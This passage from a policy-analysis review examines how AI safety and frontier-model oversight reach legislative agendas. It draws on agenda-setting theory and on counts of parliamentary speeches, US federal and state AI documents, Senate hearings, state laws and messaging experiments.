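
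However, we can't use evidence about thousands of budget changes to predict whether or when a particular issue will jump. Nobody can observe the threshold beforehand, and after ten quiet years anyone can say it must have been high. The backlog can also shrink. In the first simulation, signals in the opposite direction cancel part of it, and a few calm years might do the same for AI.

In this theory, issue type matters because legislators give some signals more weight than others. A problem such as unemployment, which has a trusted indicator, gets a response after a smaller backlog has built up. AI safety could gain some of the same advantage from a measure that people with different views accepted, even if the danger stayed just as hard to see.

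### How the public loses interest

Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, experts and interest groups may be alarmed about a problem while most of the public ignores it. Dramatic events then cause widespread alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines as people become discouraged or bored and a newer problem draws their attention. In the last stage, the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

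Three features make an issue likely to go through this cycle: a minority suffers from the problem much more than most people do, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem doesn't stay exciting for long. Catastrophic AI risk fits the second feature well, because AI companies and their customers benefit from the technology. It fits the first in an unusual way, since the danger extends to everyone but hardly anyone suffers from it now, so nothing in daily life reminds people of it. It doesn't obviously fit the third, at least while AI keeps surprising people.

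Downs thought that public concern about pollution would fade more slowly than concern about most problems, partly because pollution was visible, threatened almost everybody and allowed people to blame a few rich companies. The last two are also true of AI risk. Downs also thought that the problems he had in mind, such as poverty, had usually been worse before the public took an interest. Frontier models, by contrast, become more capable every year, so new incidents might restart the cycle before the previous one has finished.

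Downs's theory predicts that public interest in AI safety will fall after each scare, most sharply once people see what regulation would cost. A government may still act before interest falls. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern with changes in US federal organisations and found that organisational activity peaked at the same time as concern or just after it. New agencies and programmes usually outlast the public interest that produced them. An office with a legal duty to monitor frontier models could therefore keep AI safety on the formal agenda long after most voters had lost interest. If a scare produced no such institution, it would take another scare to bring the issue back.

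Of these theories, Downs's comes closest to saying that issue type itself matters. But it distinguishes issues by who suffers, who benefits and whether the subject is interesting, and these features do not correspond neatly to whether an issue is tangible. Poverty is highly tangible, yet it was one of Downs's main examples of an issue that had gone unnoticed.

### When disasters change the agenda

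Thomas Birkland, who has studied focusing events more closely than Kingdon did, defines them more narrowly. His potential focusing events are rare, harmful and concentrated on a particular community, and the public and policy makers learn of them at the same time. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) calls the launch of ChatGPT a focusing event, but it would not meet Birkland's definition because it did not suddenly harm anyone in particular. It was closer to one of Kingdon's symbols, which can still affect policy. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) argues that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity, although no disaster had happened.

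Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It relates attention after each disaster to its damage and scope, news coverage, and how many people mobilised to speak about it and in what tone. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book, this model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes because there was more politics around earthquakes. When Congress discussed earthquakes in general, witnesses talked mainly about the federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. In hurricane hearings, they talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not a particular storm had prompted the discussion.

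The comparison suggests that tangible harm alone is not enough to put an issue on the agenda. Hurricanes destroy houses as earthquakes do, and they happen more often, but they lacked the kind of expert community that earthquakes had. The earthquake experts had a programme to defend and could use one disaster to argue for preventing the next. Four kinds of disaster are too few to prove that organised groups are always necessary, but they show that similar physical harm can lead to quite different politics.

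Some disasters lead to new laws. Public anger over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation, according to Birkland. Because the debate had lasted so long, there were already advocates and draft bills when the tanker ran aground. Birkland also thinks the setting mattered, because television showed oil covering animals in what many Americans saw as pristine wilderness. The same spill in an industrial harbour might have seemed like one more in a long series.

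This implies that an AI incident will help whichever group is best prepared to explain it. If an AI system broke into a company's computers, cybersecurity experts could use the break-in to argue for better network defences, while safety advocates used it to argue for supervising developers. Cybersecurity is the older and better organised field, so its explanation might prevail even if loss of control was the deeper cause. Researchers could check this prediction against the witness lists and testimony from hearings after the incidents of 2026. Birkland looks for effects over about two years, so a quiet first few months would not show that an incident had no effect.

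### Keeping an issue off the agenda

People who would lose from a policy can avoid a fight over it by keeping the issue off the agenda. In *Cultural Strategies of Agenda Denial* (1997), Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross argued that opponents generally start with the methods that take the least effort, such as ignoring the issue or denying that a problem exists. If this fails, they attack the advocates' credibility or offer a symbolic concession, such as a committee to study the matter. If the issue keeps growing, they turn to methods that take more effort, such as legal or economic threats.

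By this reasoning, a lack of opposition to frontier oversight could be a bad sign for its supporters, since nobody needs to spend money fighting a bill that is unlikely to pass. Lobbying against it should increase as it approaches serious consideration, and opponents' arguments should change from "there is no danger" to "we already have it under control". The voluntary accord of September 2026 could support the second argument, whatever its signatories intended.

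Issue type affects how easily politicians can deny a problem. They can hardly deny a flood to people whose homes have flooded, but they can easily dismiss an unprecedented catastrophe as science fiction. Visible harm does not guarantee attention, though. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law on air pollution in 1949, while Gary, where US Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962, even though anyone there could see and smell the smoke. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power helped to keep the issue off the city's agenda, without the company having to do much.

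Claims like Crenson's are hard to test because an issue can be missing from the agenda either because powerful people suppressed it or because nobody cared about it. His comparison of Gary and East Chicago is persuasive because the two cities were similar in so many other ways. For AI safety, the best evidence would be records of lobbying, cancelled hearings and clauses removed from draft bills. Without such records, suppression by companies is only one of several explanations for inaction.

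### Technology companies in all three streams

Kingdon assumed that different people mostly work in different streams. A National University of Singapore poster gives academics and journalists as typical actors in the problem stream, consultants and administrators in the policy stream, and parties and legislators in the politics stream. Khanal and colleagues argue that the largest technology companies now work in all three. According to a summary in Brookings, these companies draw attention to some problems over others (such as regulating generative AI over AI ethics), present their own platforms as solutions, and gain political influence through lobbying and research funding.

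If the same companies help to define the problem, design the remedy and shape the politics, the streams do not meet by luck, and a company with enough resources has less need to wait for a policy window. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh call such companies "super policy entrepreneurs" (*The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, 2026). The term describes an ideal type, so no real company has to match it completely. According to NUS's *Big tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, Taeihagh and his colleagues found fewer clashes between the companies and governments than they had expected.

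The obvious prediction is that AI safety will reach the formal agenda in a form that large developers can accept. Disclosure rules and audits by firms the developer chooses should then get further than proposals for a regulator with the power to halt a model. But legislators might prefer weaker rules for their own reasons, such as fear of slowing the economy, so a weak law would not show that companies had shaped it.

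A better test would use issues on which voters and companies want different things. Suppose that large technology companies opposed a bill to make data centres pay more of the cost of the electricity grid. If it advanced while a frontier AI oversight bill they opposed just as strongly did not, that would suggest that tangible stakes can help an issue advance even without company support. If both bills stalled, company influence would be the simpler explanation. In Khanal and colleagues' account, issue type matters mainly because it affects which problems companies want to promote and which they want to keep out of discussion.

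### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

Kingdon's theory is much better at explaining outcomes than at predicting them. After a bill passes, an analyst can nearly always find a problem that worried people, an available proposal and a favourable political mood, and conclude that the streams met. If the bill fails, the analyst can conclude that a stream was missing. The push for chip restrictions in November 2026 fits the theory very well, but so would its failure. Brookings reports a resulting doubt about whether the framework can produce testable hypotheses or only descriptions. Birkland concedes the same weakness in his own work, which he calls "entirely retrodictive" because nobody can know how much an event focused attention until its effects have appeared.

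Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis (2016) replied by proposing conditions that a researcher can check in advance, which Brookings summarises. In the problem stream, success is more likely after a sudden change in an indicator, credible evidence that a past policy has failed, or a focusing event. Proposals do better when they are technically feasible, fit prevailing values and don't cost the government too much. In politics, success is more likely when the governing party "owns" the subject, the proposal fits the national mood, and organised opposition is limited. They also suggest judging advocates by their persistence, access to people in power and skill at building coalitions.

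As of early December 2026, frontier oversight meets some of these conditions. There have been AI incidents, though no catastrophe, and oversight would cost the government fairly little because developers would pay for much of it. The public mood seems favourable. But there is no agreed indicator of catastrophic risk, auditors have little experience with frontier models, and neither party clearly owns the issue. Democrats will control the next Congress, but they will face a president wary of restricting the industry. Organised opposition is hard to rate because company leaders who favour oversight in general may still fight a particular bill.

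Turning these readings into a forecast takes judgement, because the conditions aren't weighted and there is no rule for how many a proposal must meet. A reasonable forecast is that frontier AI oversight is more likely to get hearings and real bargaining in the next Congress than to become law. This forecast would be wrong if committees ignored the subject for two years, or if Congress quickly passed a strong bill without a new disaster.

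## What legislatures discuss when they discuss AI: counts of documents, speeches and hearings

Researchers have tested some of these ideas by counting what legislators and officials say and write about AI. If tangible stakes help issues reach the agenda, jobs and pollution should appear in these records more often than the danger of losing control of an AI system. They do in the reports of American state committees, but not in federal documents. In the one large study of parliaments around the world, AI of any kind accounts for less than 2% of speeches.

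### AI and jobs in 33 parliaments

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches that legislators and ministers gave in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched the speeches for words connected with AI and automation, then used a language model to identify those that linked the technology to work, including jobs, wages and how employers monitor staff.

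The share of speeches that touched on AI rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. Over the same period, the share of those AI speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two figures, AI and work went from about 0.2% of all speeches to just under 0.6%, or one speech in 175. The topic roughly tripled in three years and is still tiny. (The search was deliberately broad, so the AI totals probably include some speeches that only mention automation in passing.)

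Growing interest in work is to be expected if tangible issues have an advantage, but the responses speakers proposed are more surprising. Of these, 55.2% were investment in AI or help with adopting it, 21.8% were regulation or restriction, 20.6% were training, and only 2.3% were compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a shorter working week. Few of the proposals would replace lost incomes, even though lost jobs and incomes made up more than half of what speakers said about AI as a threat to work. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the people who will lose from AI may not yet form a stable group large enough to organise around. On this explanation, job losses are material, but too few people have experienced them so far to form such a group.

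Copyright and the protection of creative work and the media made up 36.1% of the regulatory responses, compared with 27.2% for safeguards against job loss. This breakdown is exploratory and meant only as an aid to interpretation. Still, writers and publishers already have trade associations and a familiar legal right to defend, which may matter more than the number of people at risk.

Parties talked about AI and work to a similar extent but said very different things. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work, while 80–86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. Speakers from governing parties leaned further towards opportunity than the opposition did, and the American speeches also leaned strongly that way. Since these politicians were all discussing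 the same technology, the stakes alone can't explain how they presented it.

Chueri and Törnberg did not sort the other AI speeches by subject, and in 2026 these were two-thirds of the total. Since some of them may have been about catastrophic risk, the study shows that work gets little attention compared with everything else a parliament discusses, but not whether it gets more attention than safety.

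### Security comes first in federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) includes catastrophic risks in its count. It covers 684 US federal bills, laws, executive orders and agency papers about AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model scored each document on 24 risks. A risk got the lowest score if the document never mentioned it and the middle score if the document mentioned it briefly without specific measures. The top score required explicit measures with clear procedures, usually a paragraph or more.

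Weak security in AI systems, which attackers could exploit, appeared in the most documents. There were 332, almost half the total, and 73 of them covered it in detail. Lack of capability or robustness, meaning that systems perform unreliably, appeared in 261 documents (71 in detail). Environmental harm appeared in only 38 documents (2 in detail), and inequality and worse employment in only 36 (7 in detail).

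The most speculative danger on the list, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with what people want, also appeared in 38 documents, 10 of which covered it in detail. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at developing weapons, appeared in 123, with 40 in detail. A third category relevant to frontier oversight, the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, appeared in 112. One document can mention all three, so the number that mention at least one is between 123 and 273, or 18% to 40% of the total. Even the lower figure is more than three times the figure for jobs.

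This is evidence against the view that economic issues always get the most attention. Hung and colleagues point out that risks with an established regulatory category, such as privacy and security, tend to get more coverage. Federal agencies already have staff and standards for dealing with security flaws, for example. Gaps in coverage tend to occur where a harm is complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible for it. Losing a job to AI is a material harm, but its cause is hard to trace, and this evidence suggests that being hard to trace affects coverage more than being material does.

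The federal government's own duties probably also shaped what the documents covered, since officials wrote mostly about areas the government itself runs. National security came up in 415 of the 684 documents and finance in only 93, even though the typical expert in a separate survey of 272 rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks.

The study is good evidence that federal documents seldom discuss the economic harms of AI, but much weaker evidence about how often they discuss economic stakes in general, because its list contains only risks. A document devoted to growth and investment could mention none of the 24. The list also has no category for household electricity bills, the tangible AI issue that has perhaps done best in Congress. "Environmental harm" covers the energy that data centres use and the carbon they emit, but a bill about who pays for new power lines need not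 mention either. The category closest to the race with China is competition that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems, and 251 documents mention it.

### How coding errors distort small numbers

Hung and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify 684 documents, and some of the classifications will be wrong. An earlier project had chosen that model after comparing several models with human experts on only six documents. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs more extensive validation.

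Errors distort the counts for rare categories most. If the model wrongly found AI pursuing its own goals in 2% of the documents that never mention it, that would create about 13 false mentions, a third of the 38 it reported. The same error rate would account for only about seven of the 332 documents on security. Missed mentions would lower the counts instead. Errors of this size are far too small to explain the gap between security and jobs, but the counts for own goals (38), environmental harm (38) and jobs (36) are too close to rank.

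Chueri and Törnberg checked their model more thoroughly. On 538 speeches, its labels matched the lead human coder's 97.8% of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. A second person coded 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen largely for their difficulty, and agreement fell to 85.8%. The lower figure is the better guide to borderline speeches. Neither test covers speeches that the original word search missed, because the model was never given them.

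Hung and colleagues also gave every document equal weight. A section of a flood-forecasting act that sets up research fellowships at the National Weather Service counts as much as a major executive order. Their collection leaves out most laws that apply to AI without naming it. Employment law, for example, might already cover some of the harms to workers. If so, the thin coverage of those harms in AI documents would be a smaller gap than it appears.

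### State committees have almost the opposite concerns

When Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) did the research for *Regulating AI*, 31 US states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 of these had published reports. The researchers read all 18, sorted the risks into the same 24 categories that Hung and colleagues used, and compared the results with 65 documents from the research literature.

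None of the 18 reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals, while 48% of the research documents did. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if each report had independently had a 48% chance of discussing it, the probability that none did would be less than one in 100,000.

The table compares the two studies on nine of the risks. The numbers of state reports are calculated from Migineishvili and colleagues' percentages.

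| Risk | Federal documents that mention it (of 684) | Federal documents that cover it in detail | State reports that mention it (of 18) | Share of research literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 3 | 37% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 4 | 56% |
| Unsafe competition | 251 | 41 | 1 | 19% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 2 | 25% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 3 | 57% |
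| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 11 | 63% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 0 | 48% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 3 | 38% |
| Inequality and worse employment | 36 | 7 | 8 | 41% |

(For cyberattacks and mass harm, Migineishvili and colleagues write 13% in one place and 16% in another. Only the second is possible with 18 reports.)

Jobs rank last of the nine in the federal documents but second in the state reports. Security ranks first in the federal documents, but only three state reports mention it. Some of the state reports run to 100 pages, so they may have more room than a short bill to mention any given risk. That would raise all the state figures, but it wouldn't reverse their order.

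A more likely reason is that states have different responsibilities. Eleven of the committees listed economic growth among their aims, and ten wanted to improve government services. Wisconsin's was a task force on the workforce, so we would expect it to discuss employment. States have no army or foreign policy, and a committee that meets to advise on schools and hiring has little reason to bring up machines that resist control. If so, where people discuss AI influences which risks they raise at least as much as the nature of the risk does. That fits the idea that advocates should choose their venue carefully, and suggests that a state workforce committee is a poor venue for raising catastrophic risk.

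The research documents don't show that half of AI researchers worry about AI pursuing its own goals. All 65 were included because they set out to classify AI risks, and anyone who does that will produce a long list. But the length of those lists can't explain why the state reports omit this risk, since the reports mentioned some other risks more often than the research documents did. Half of the state reports mentioned systems that work less well for some groups of people than for others, compared with 17% of the research documents.

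The committees also discussed the benefits of AI more fully than the risks. Migineishvili and colleagues gave each report up to two points each for how fully it covered the benefits and risks of AI in a given area. Across the 18 reports, government services got 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks, while health got 23 for benefits and 17 for risks. The choice of advisers may have contributed. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, and only three represented civic groups.

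### Senators heard about catastrophe and set a pause aside

Industry influence is a less convincing explanation for silence about AI's own goals, because company leaders have raised catastrophic risks themselves, including in the Senate. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Three were about rules for AI in general, and the others were about journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

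Leach grouped statements by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

The witnesses included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Altman told the senators that his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

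The danger was discussed at the hearing, and the chairman seems to have taken it seriously, but he ruled out one of the remedies. A count of hearings or mentions would correctly record this as attention to catastrophic risk, but would miss that the belief in AI's inevitability had already narrowed what the senators were prepared to consider.

The benefits that impressed the senators were at least as intangible as the dangers, because nobody had experienced them yet. Altman said he hoped AI would help cure cancer, but added that current systems could not do such things. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Russell put the value of general-purpose AI that matches human abilities at $14 quadrillion or more, a sum that is hard to compare with anything people have experienced. If legislators will give weight to a cure that does not exist, the fact that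 a catastrophe has not happened yet does not fully explain why they hesitate to act on the risk. It may matter more that avoiding a catastrophe means restricting a large industry, while the hoped-for benefits require no sacrifice from anyone.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Leach quotes representative passages but doesn't say how common each theme was. Leach mainly studies industry influence, and someone studying another question might have identified different themes. The industry's share of the witnesses is also uncertain, because Leach reports ten of sixteen participants in one passage but counts 21 witnesses elsewhere. All six hearings took place in one subcommittee, under a Democratic majority.

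### Mentioning a risk is easy

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) provides the clearest example of how counting mentions can mislead. Of the 63 federal strategy documents from 2016–2020, 59 discussed AI in terms of innovation, 57 in terms of ethics, and only 37 in terms of rivalry with other countries. Going by these counts, ethics would seem nearly as important to the government as innovation.

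Almost 96% of the events mentioned in the documents were things like technical advances, military competition and AI's performance in games. Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, and the public warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. General statements about ethics often led to no specific proposal. Some of the proposals that did appear treated ethics as a means to something else. For example, officials wanted trustworthy AI so that more people would use it.

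Schiff did all the coding alone, and most of the documents came from the executive branch, so they are weak evidence about Congress. But the newer federal documents show the same gap between mentioning a risk and dealing with it. None of the 24 risks got detailed treatment in even half of the documents that mentioned it. The figure was 22% for security, clearly the most mentioned risk, and 26% for AI pursuing its own goals, though very few documents mentioned that risk.

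Hung and colleagues interpret this cautiously. Officials may keep a document vague on purpose so that it stays useful as the technology changes. Or they may acknowledge a risk without intending to make enforceable rules about it, which is the kind of reassurance Edelman described. A document's length and detail don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show what position it takes, since a legislator can bring up job losses in order to dismiss them.

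### What state legislatures file and what they pass

Laws are harder to produce than mentions, so they are a better sign of priority. Counts of state laws are also more recent, running to the beginning of July 2026. The federal documents stop on 20 January 2026 and the parliamentary speeches in April, so neither covers the AI incidents of that summer or the November elections.

According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker from a firm that follows state bills for clients, state legislators introduced 635 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed 99 of them. In 2025 they introduced 1,208 and passed 145. The number of laws rose by almost half, while the share of bills that passed fell from 16% to 12%. Both rates are close to the average for state bills on all subjects, which MultiState puts at under 15%. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists 144 laws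 for 2025, one fewer than the tracker, and found that 27 of them contained no mandates.

These totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. MultiState counts bills on self-driving vehicles, facial recognition, study committees and spending on AI education. In Tech Policy Press, Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University counts 159 AI laws for 2025, plus 37 on data centres. CAID, which tracks state AI legislation, lists 108 AI-related bills in Colorado between 2021 and early 2026, nearly three times the 38 that were mainly about AI.

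Figures by topic are less complete. For 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* found that bills on AI in health care, on chatbots and on safeguards for innovation passed legislatures most often. Many bills that year also dealt with sexual imagery. In 2026, chatbots became the main topic. Brennen counted more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend, and 14 laws by 1 July. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, counted close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, and at least a dozen of them became law.

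Far fewer states considered bills on frontier models. Brennen found only "a handful" of states with bills like the laws that California and New York had passed in 2025. Only Illinois enacted a full law of this kind, although Connecticut adopted protections for employees who report problems at frontier developers.

Chatbot bills far outnumbered frontier bills, but they may not have passed at a higher rate. Fourteen of more than 100 chatbot bills became law, a rate of at most 14%, which is about average. If "a handful" of frontier bills means five to ten, the one that passed gives a rate of 10% to 20%, though with a single law this is not much better than a guess. The comparison weakly suggests that the type of issue affects how many legislators want to file a bill more than it affects the bill's chances afterwards. Brennen gives no totals for bills introduced on other topics, so his figures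 can't be used to calculate the same rate for data centres.

Chatbot safety has most of the traits an issue needs to spread among legislators. The potential victims are often children, parents can immediately understand the harm, and the usual remedy, a warning that the chatbot is not human, is cheap. The issue also appeals to both parties. Republicans controlled eight of the 14 states that passed chatbot laws in 2026, and Democrats controlled six. Bills against discrimination by automated systems have fared worse. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections, with Colorado cutting back its 2024 law. Being denied a job or a loan is a serious material harm, but applicants rejected by software rarely find out why.

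In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws that they considered burdensome, but the order still allowed states to regulate child safety and data centre infrastructure. Brennen thinks these exceptions may also have steered legislators towards those two subjects, but notes that both would probably have been popular anyway.

The totals only partly support this idea. Chatbot laws went from two states in 2025 to 14 in the first half of 2026. But states had passed 27 data centre laws by 1 July 2025, before the order existed, and 28 by the same date a year later. A count by topic would show almost no change in data centre laws, even though their content changed. For most of the previous 15 years, these laws had done little except give data centres tax breaks. In 2026, many of the new ones imposed restrictions or tried to protect households from higher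 electricity bills.

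## Which signals move legislators and the public: time series and experiments

Two other methods help explain why legislators took up one AI topic and not another, which counts like these can't do. Researchers can check whether legislators start talking about a subject after the public does, or they can send people randomly assigned messages and compare the responses. Daniel Schiff, who coded the federal strategy documents from 2016–2020, has used both methods to study American legislators. More recent experiments have tested messages on the public, and extinction has been one of the weakest arguments for action.

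### Whether Congress follows the public

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected about 4.9 million public messages posted on Twitter (now X) with the hashtag #AI between January 2017 and December 2019. He compared them with 1,477 messages about AI from members of the 115th and 116th Congresses and with 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used lists of keywords to identify three issue frames. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of growth and productivity, the competition frame as a contest with China, and the ethics frame covers bias, inequality, rights and safety. One message could contain several frames.

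The simpler of his two analyses tests whether Congress posts more about AI in the same weeks as the public does, after adjusting for trends. The table shows the results for a one-standard-deviation rise in public messages, a fairly large but not unusual increase. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none.

| Subject of the messages | Usual messages from Congress per week | Extra messages from Congress | Increase | p-value |
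|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

(A total of 1,477 messages in three years would be more than nine a week, so the 6.66 presumably comes from a narrower count. With nine, the first increase would be about 16%.)

Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. The evidence for influence on the first two is stronger than the evidence against influence on the other two. The innovation and ethics effects differ by 0.20 messages a week, with a standard error of about 0.26 (calculated from the p-values, treating the estimates as independent), so chance could easily produce the difference. The competition estimate is even less certain, since it is compatible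 with anything from a fall of nearly a fifth to a rise of about a quarter. Schiff acknowledges that the public may have some influence on ethics.

The same-week analysis also can't show who moved first. Both results describe the same tendency for messages from Congress and the public to rise and fall together, and their p-values are almost identical. Congress's apparent effect on the public was only 2.4%, but much of the gap between the two effects reflects different starting volumes rather than one-sided influence. One or two extra messages are a large percentage increase for Congress, which posted seven a week, but a negligible one for the public, which posted 31,000.

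To get at the order of events, Schiff used a vector autoregression, a method that economists often use for forecasting. It predicts each series from the recent past of every series. With two weeks of history, the equation for Congress is:

C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + c₁P(t−1) + c₂P(t−2) + d₁N(t−1) + d₂N(t−2) + error

Here C(t) is the number of messages from Congress in week t, P is the number from the public and N is the number of newspaper articles. P and N have equations of the same form. If both c terms are zero, knowing how much the public posted over the past two weeks doesn't improve a forecast based on Congress's own earlier messages and the news. If they are positive, Congress tends to post more after the public does.

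Schiff then used the model to simulate a sudden rise in public attention. Congress posted more about AI and about innovation in the following weeks, but there was no clear effect for ethics or competition. The public's posts accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in how much Congress posted about AI. A simulated rise in Congress's attention had no visible effect on the public. This asymmetry is meaningful, unlike the earlier one, because the model uses the order of events.

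This order still doesn't show that one caused the other, because the model leaves out events that could affect both. A product launch, for example, might excite people who post about AI one week and reach members of Congress the next. But newspaper coverage and public posts did not rise and fall together, which is slight evidence against this explanation, since they probably would have if big news stories were moving everyone.

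The people counted as the "public" here put #AI in their messages, so they are likely to work in technology or follow it closely. They mentioned innovation in 19% of their posts and ethics in 5%. An earlier study of 100 policy topics by Pablo Barberá and colleagues (2019) found that the general public did not lead Congress, though more attentive groups, such as party supporters, did to a modest degree. Users of the hashtag look more like an attentive group than like voters at large, so Schiff's result may show that legislators notice AI enthusiasts.

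Ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half of them in three years, overtaking innovation, while competition went from almost none to about a quarter. Schiff did not find that the public led Congress on either frame, and ethics rose only from 5–6% to 8% of the public's own messages. A frame can evidently become much more common in Congress without a push from the people talking about AI online. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022), the dissertation from which this research grew, describes the early AI agenda as driven mainly by experts.

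His frames also don't match the division between tangible and intangible issues. "Innovation" mostly means growth that AI might bring, which is intangible, and "ethics" includes hiring discrimination, a tangible harm that denies people jobs. Catastrophic risk has no frame of its own, because safety was one item among many under ethics. The study hardly measured AI safety, so it doesn't prove that legislators ignore the public on it.

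### Emails to 7,300 state legislative offices

An experiment can rule out outside events as an explanation by assigning messages at random. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices got a story, some got expert information, and a control group got only a description of the think tank. The emails also presented AI as an issue of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded whether anyone in each office clicked links to further material, registered for a webinar or attended it.

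Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so they don't show how many offices responded. If 3% of the control group had engaged, for example, expert information would have raised the rate to 3.8% and stories to 4.0%, a difference of about two offices in a thousand. The researchers reasonably treat the two approaches as equally effective.

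A story worked as well as expertise in getting legislative offices' interest, even though offices might be expected to want facts and figures about a subject they don't understand, or to ignore it. This is encouraging for a technical issue like frontier oversight, because an advocate can apparently get an office's interest without leading with technical detail.

The ethical frame did as well as the competition frame, which the researchers also describe as economic. That seems to conflict with the time series, in which public talk about ethics had no clear effect on Congress. But the two studies asked different things. The time series asks whose talk legislators follow, and the experiment asks what they will click on when a think tank writes to them. A legislator could take an interest in AI ethics and still pay little attention to what strangers post about it. (The experiment's competition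 frame also mixes economic and strategic stakes, which the time series keeps apart.)

Engagement was higher in more professional legislatures, which typically have longer sessions, better pay and more staff. It was also higher in states with less experience of AI policy. The second result may no longer hold, because states have since passed so many AI laws that an email introducing the subject is probably much less novel.

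The main gap for AI safety is that the Schiffs did not test a message about catastrophe. More recent evidence includes the record of ControlAI, a British campaign group that has used arguments about extinction to persuade more than a hundred members of the UK Parliament to back AI safety measures publicly. The campaign had no comparison group, so an argument about jobs or children might have recruited more. Still, its record is evidence against the idea that legislators won't listen to arguments about extinction at all.

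### Which harms make the public willing to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial to find out which of eleven AI harms would make people act. The researchers registered their plan in advance. The 3,467 participants, all British adults, read about AI harms and then answered questions about what they were willing to do. According to advocates' summaries of the results, environmental harm ranked highest on the resulting index, with a score of 100. Job loss scored 58, damage to human relationships 38, and human extinction came last with 14.

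A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index scores each harm relative to the strongest one. If so, it shows the order of the harms but not the absolute size of the differences between them. If reading about the environment made 7% more people willing to act and reading about extinction made 1% more willing, the scores would be 100 and 14. They would be the same if the figures were 0.7% and 0.1%, in which case neither text had much effect.

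The middle of the ranking is probably uncertain too. If each participant read about only one harm, each group had about 300 people. With about a quarter of people taking some action, two groups would have to differ by roughly seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is therefore more believable than the exact position of job loss.

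More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so the trial measured behavior, not just stated intentions. But the overall figure can't show which harm persuaded them, or how many would have signed without reading anything.

Anger, a sense that the harm was close to home, and concern for other people were all associated with willingness to act, while anxiety and fatalism were not. This is weaker evidence than the ranking because the researchers could randomly assign texts but not emotions. People already inclined to sign petitions may get angry more easily.

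Job loss is the AI harm that people most readily bring up, and it is highly tangible, yet it did much worse than environmental harm. If tangibility explained the ranking, job loss should have been near the top. Familiarity may explain the difference. Britons have heard environmental arguments for decades and know what a campaigner wants them to do about a polluter, so the subject is close to what Carmines and Stimson call an easy issue. It is much less obvious how signing something would help with a job that software might take in five years.

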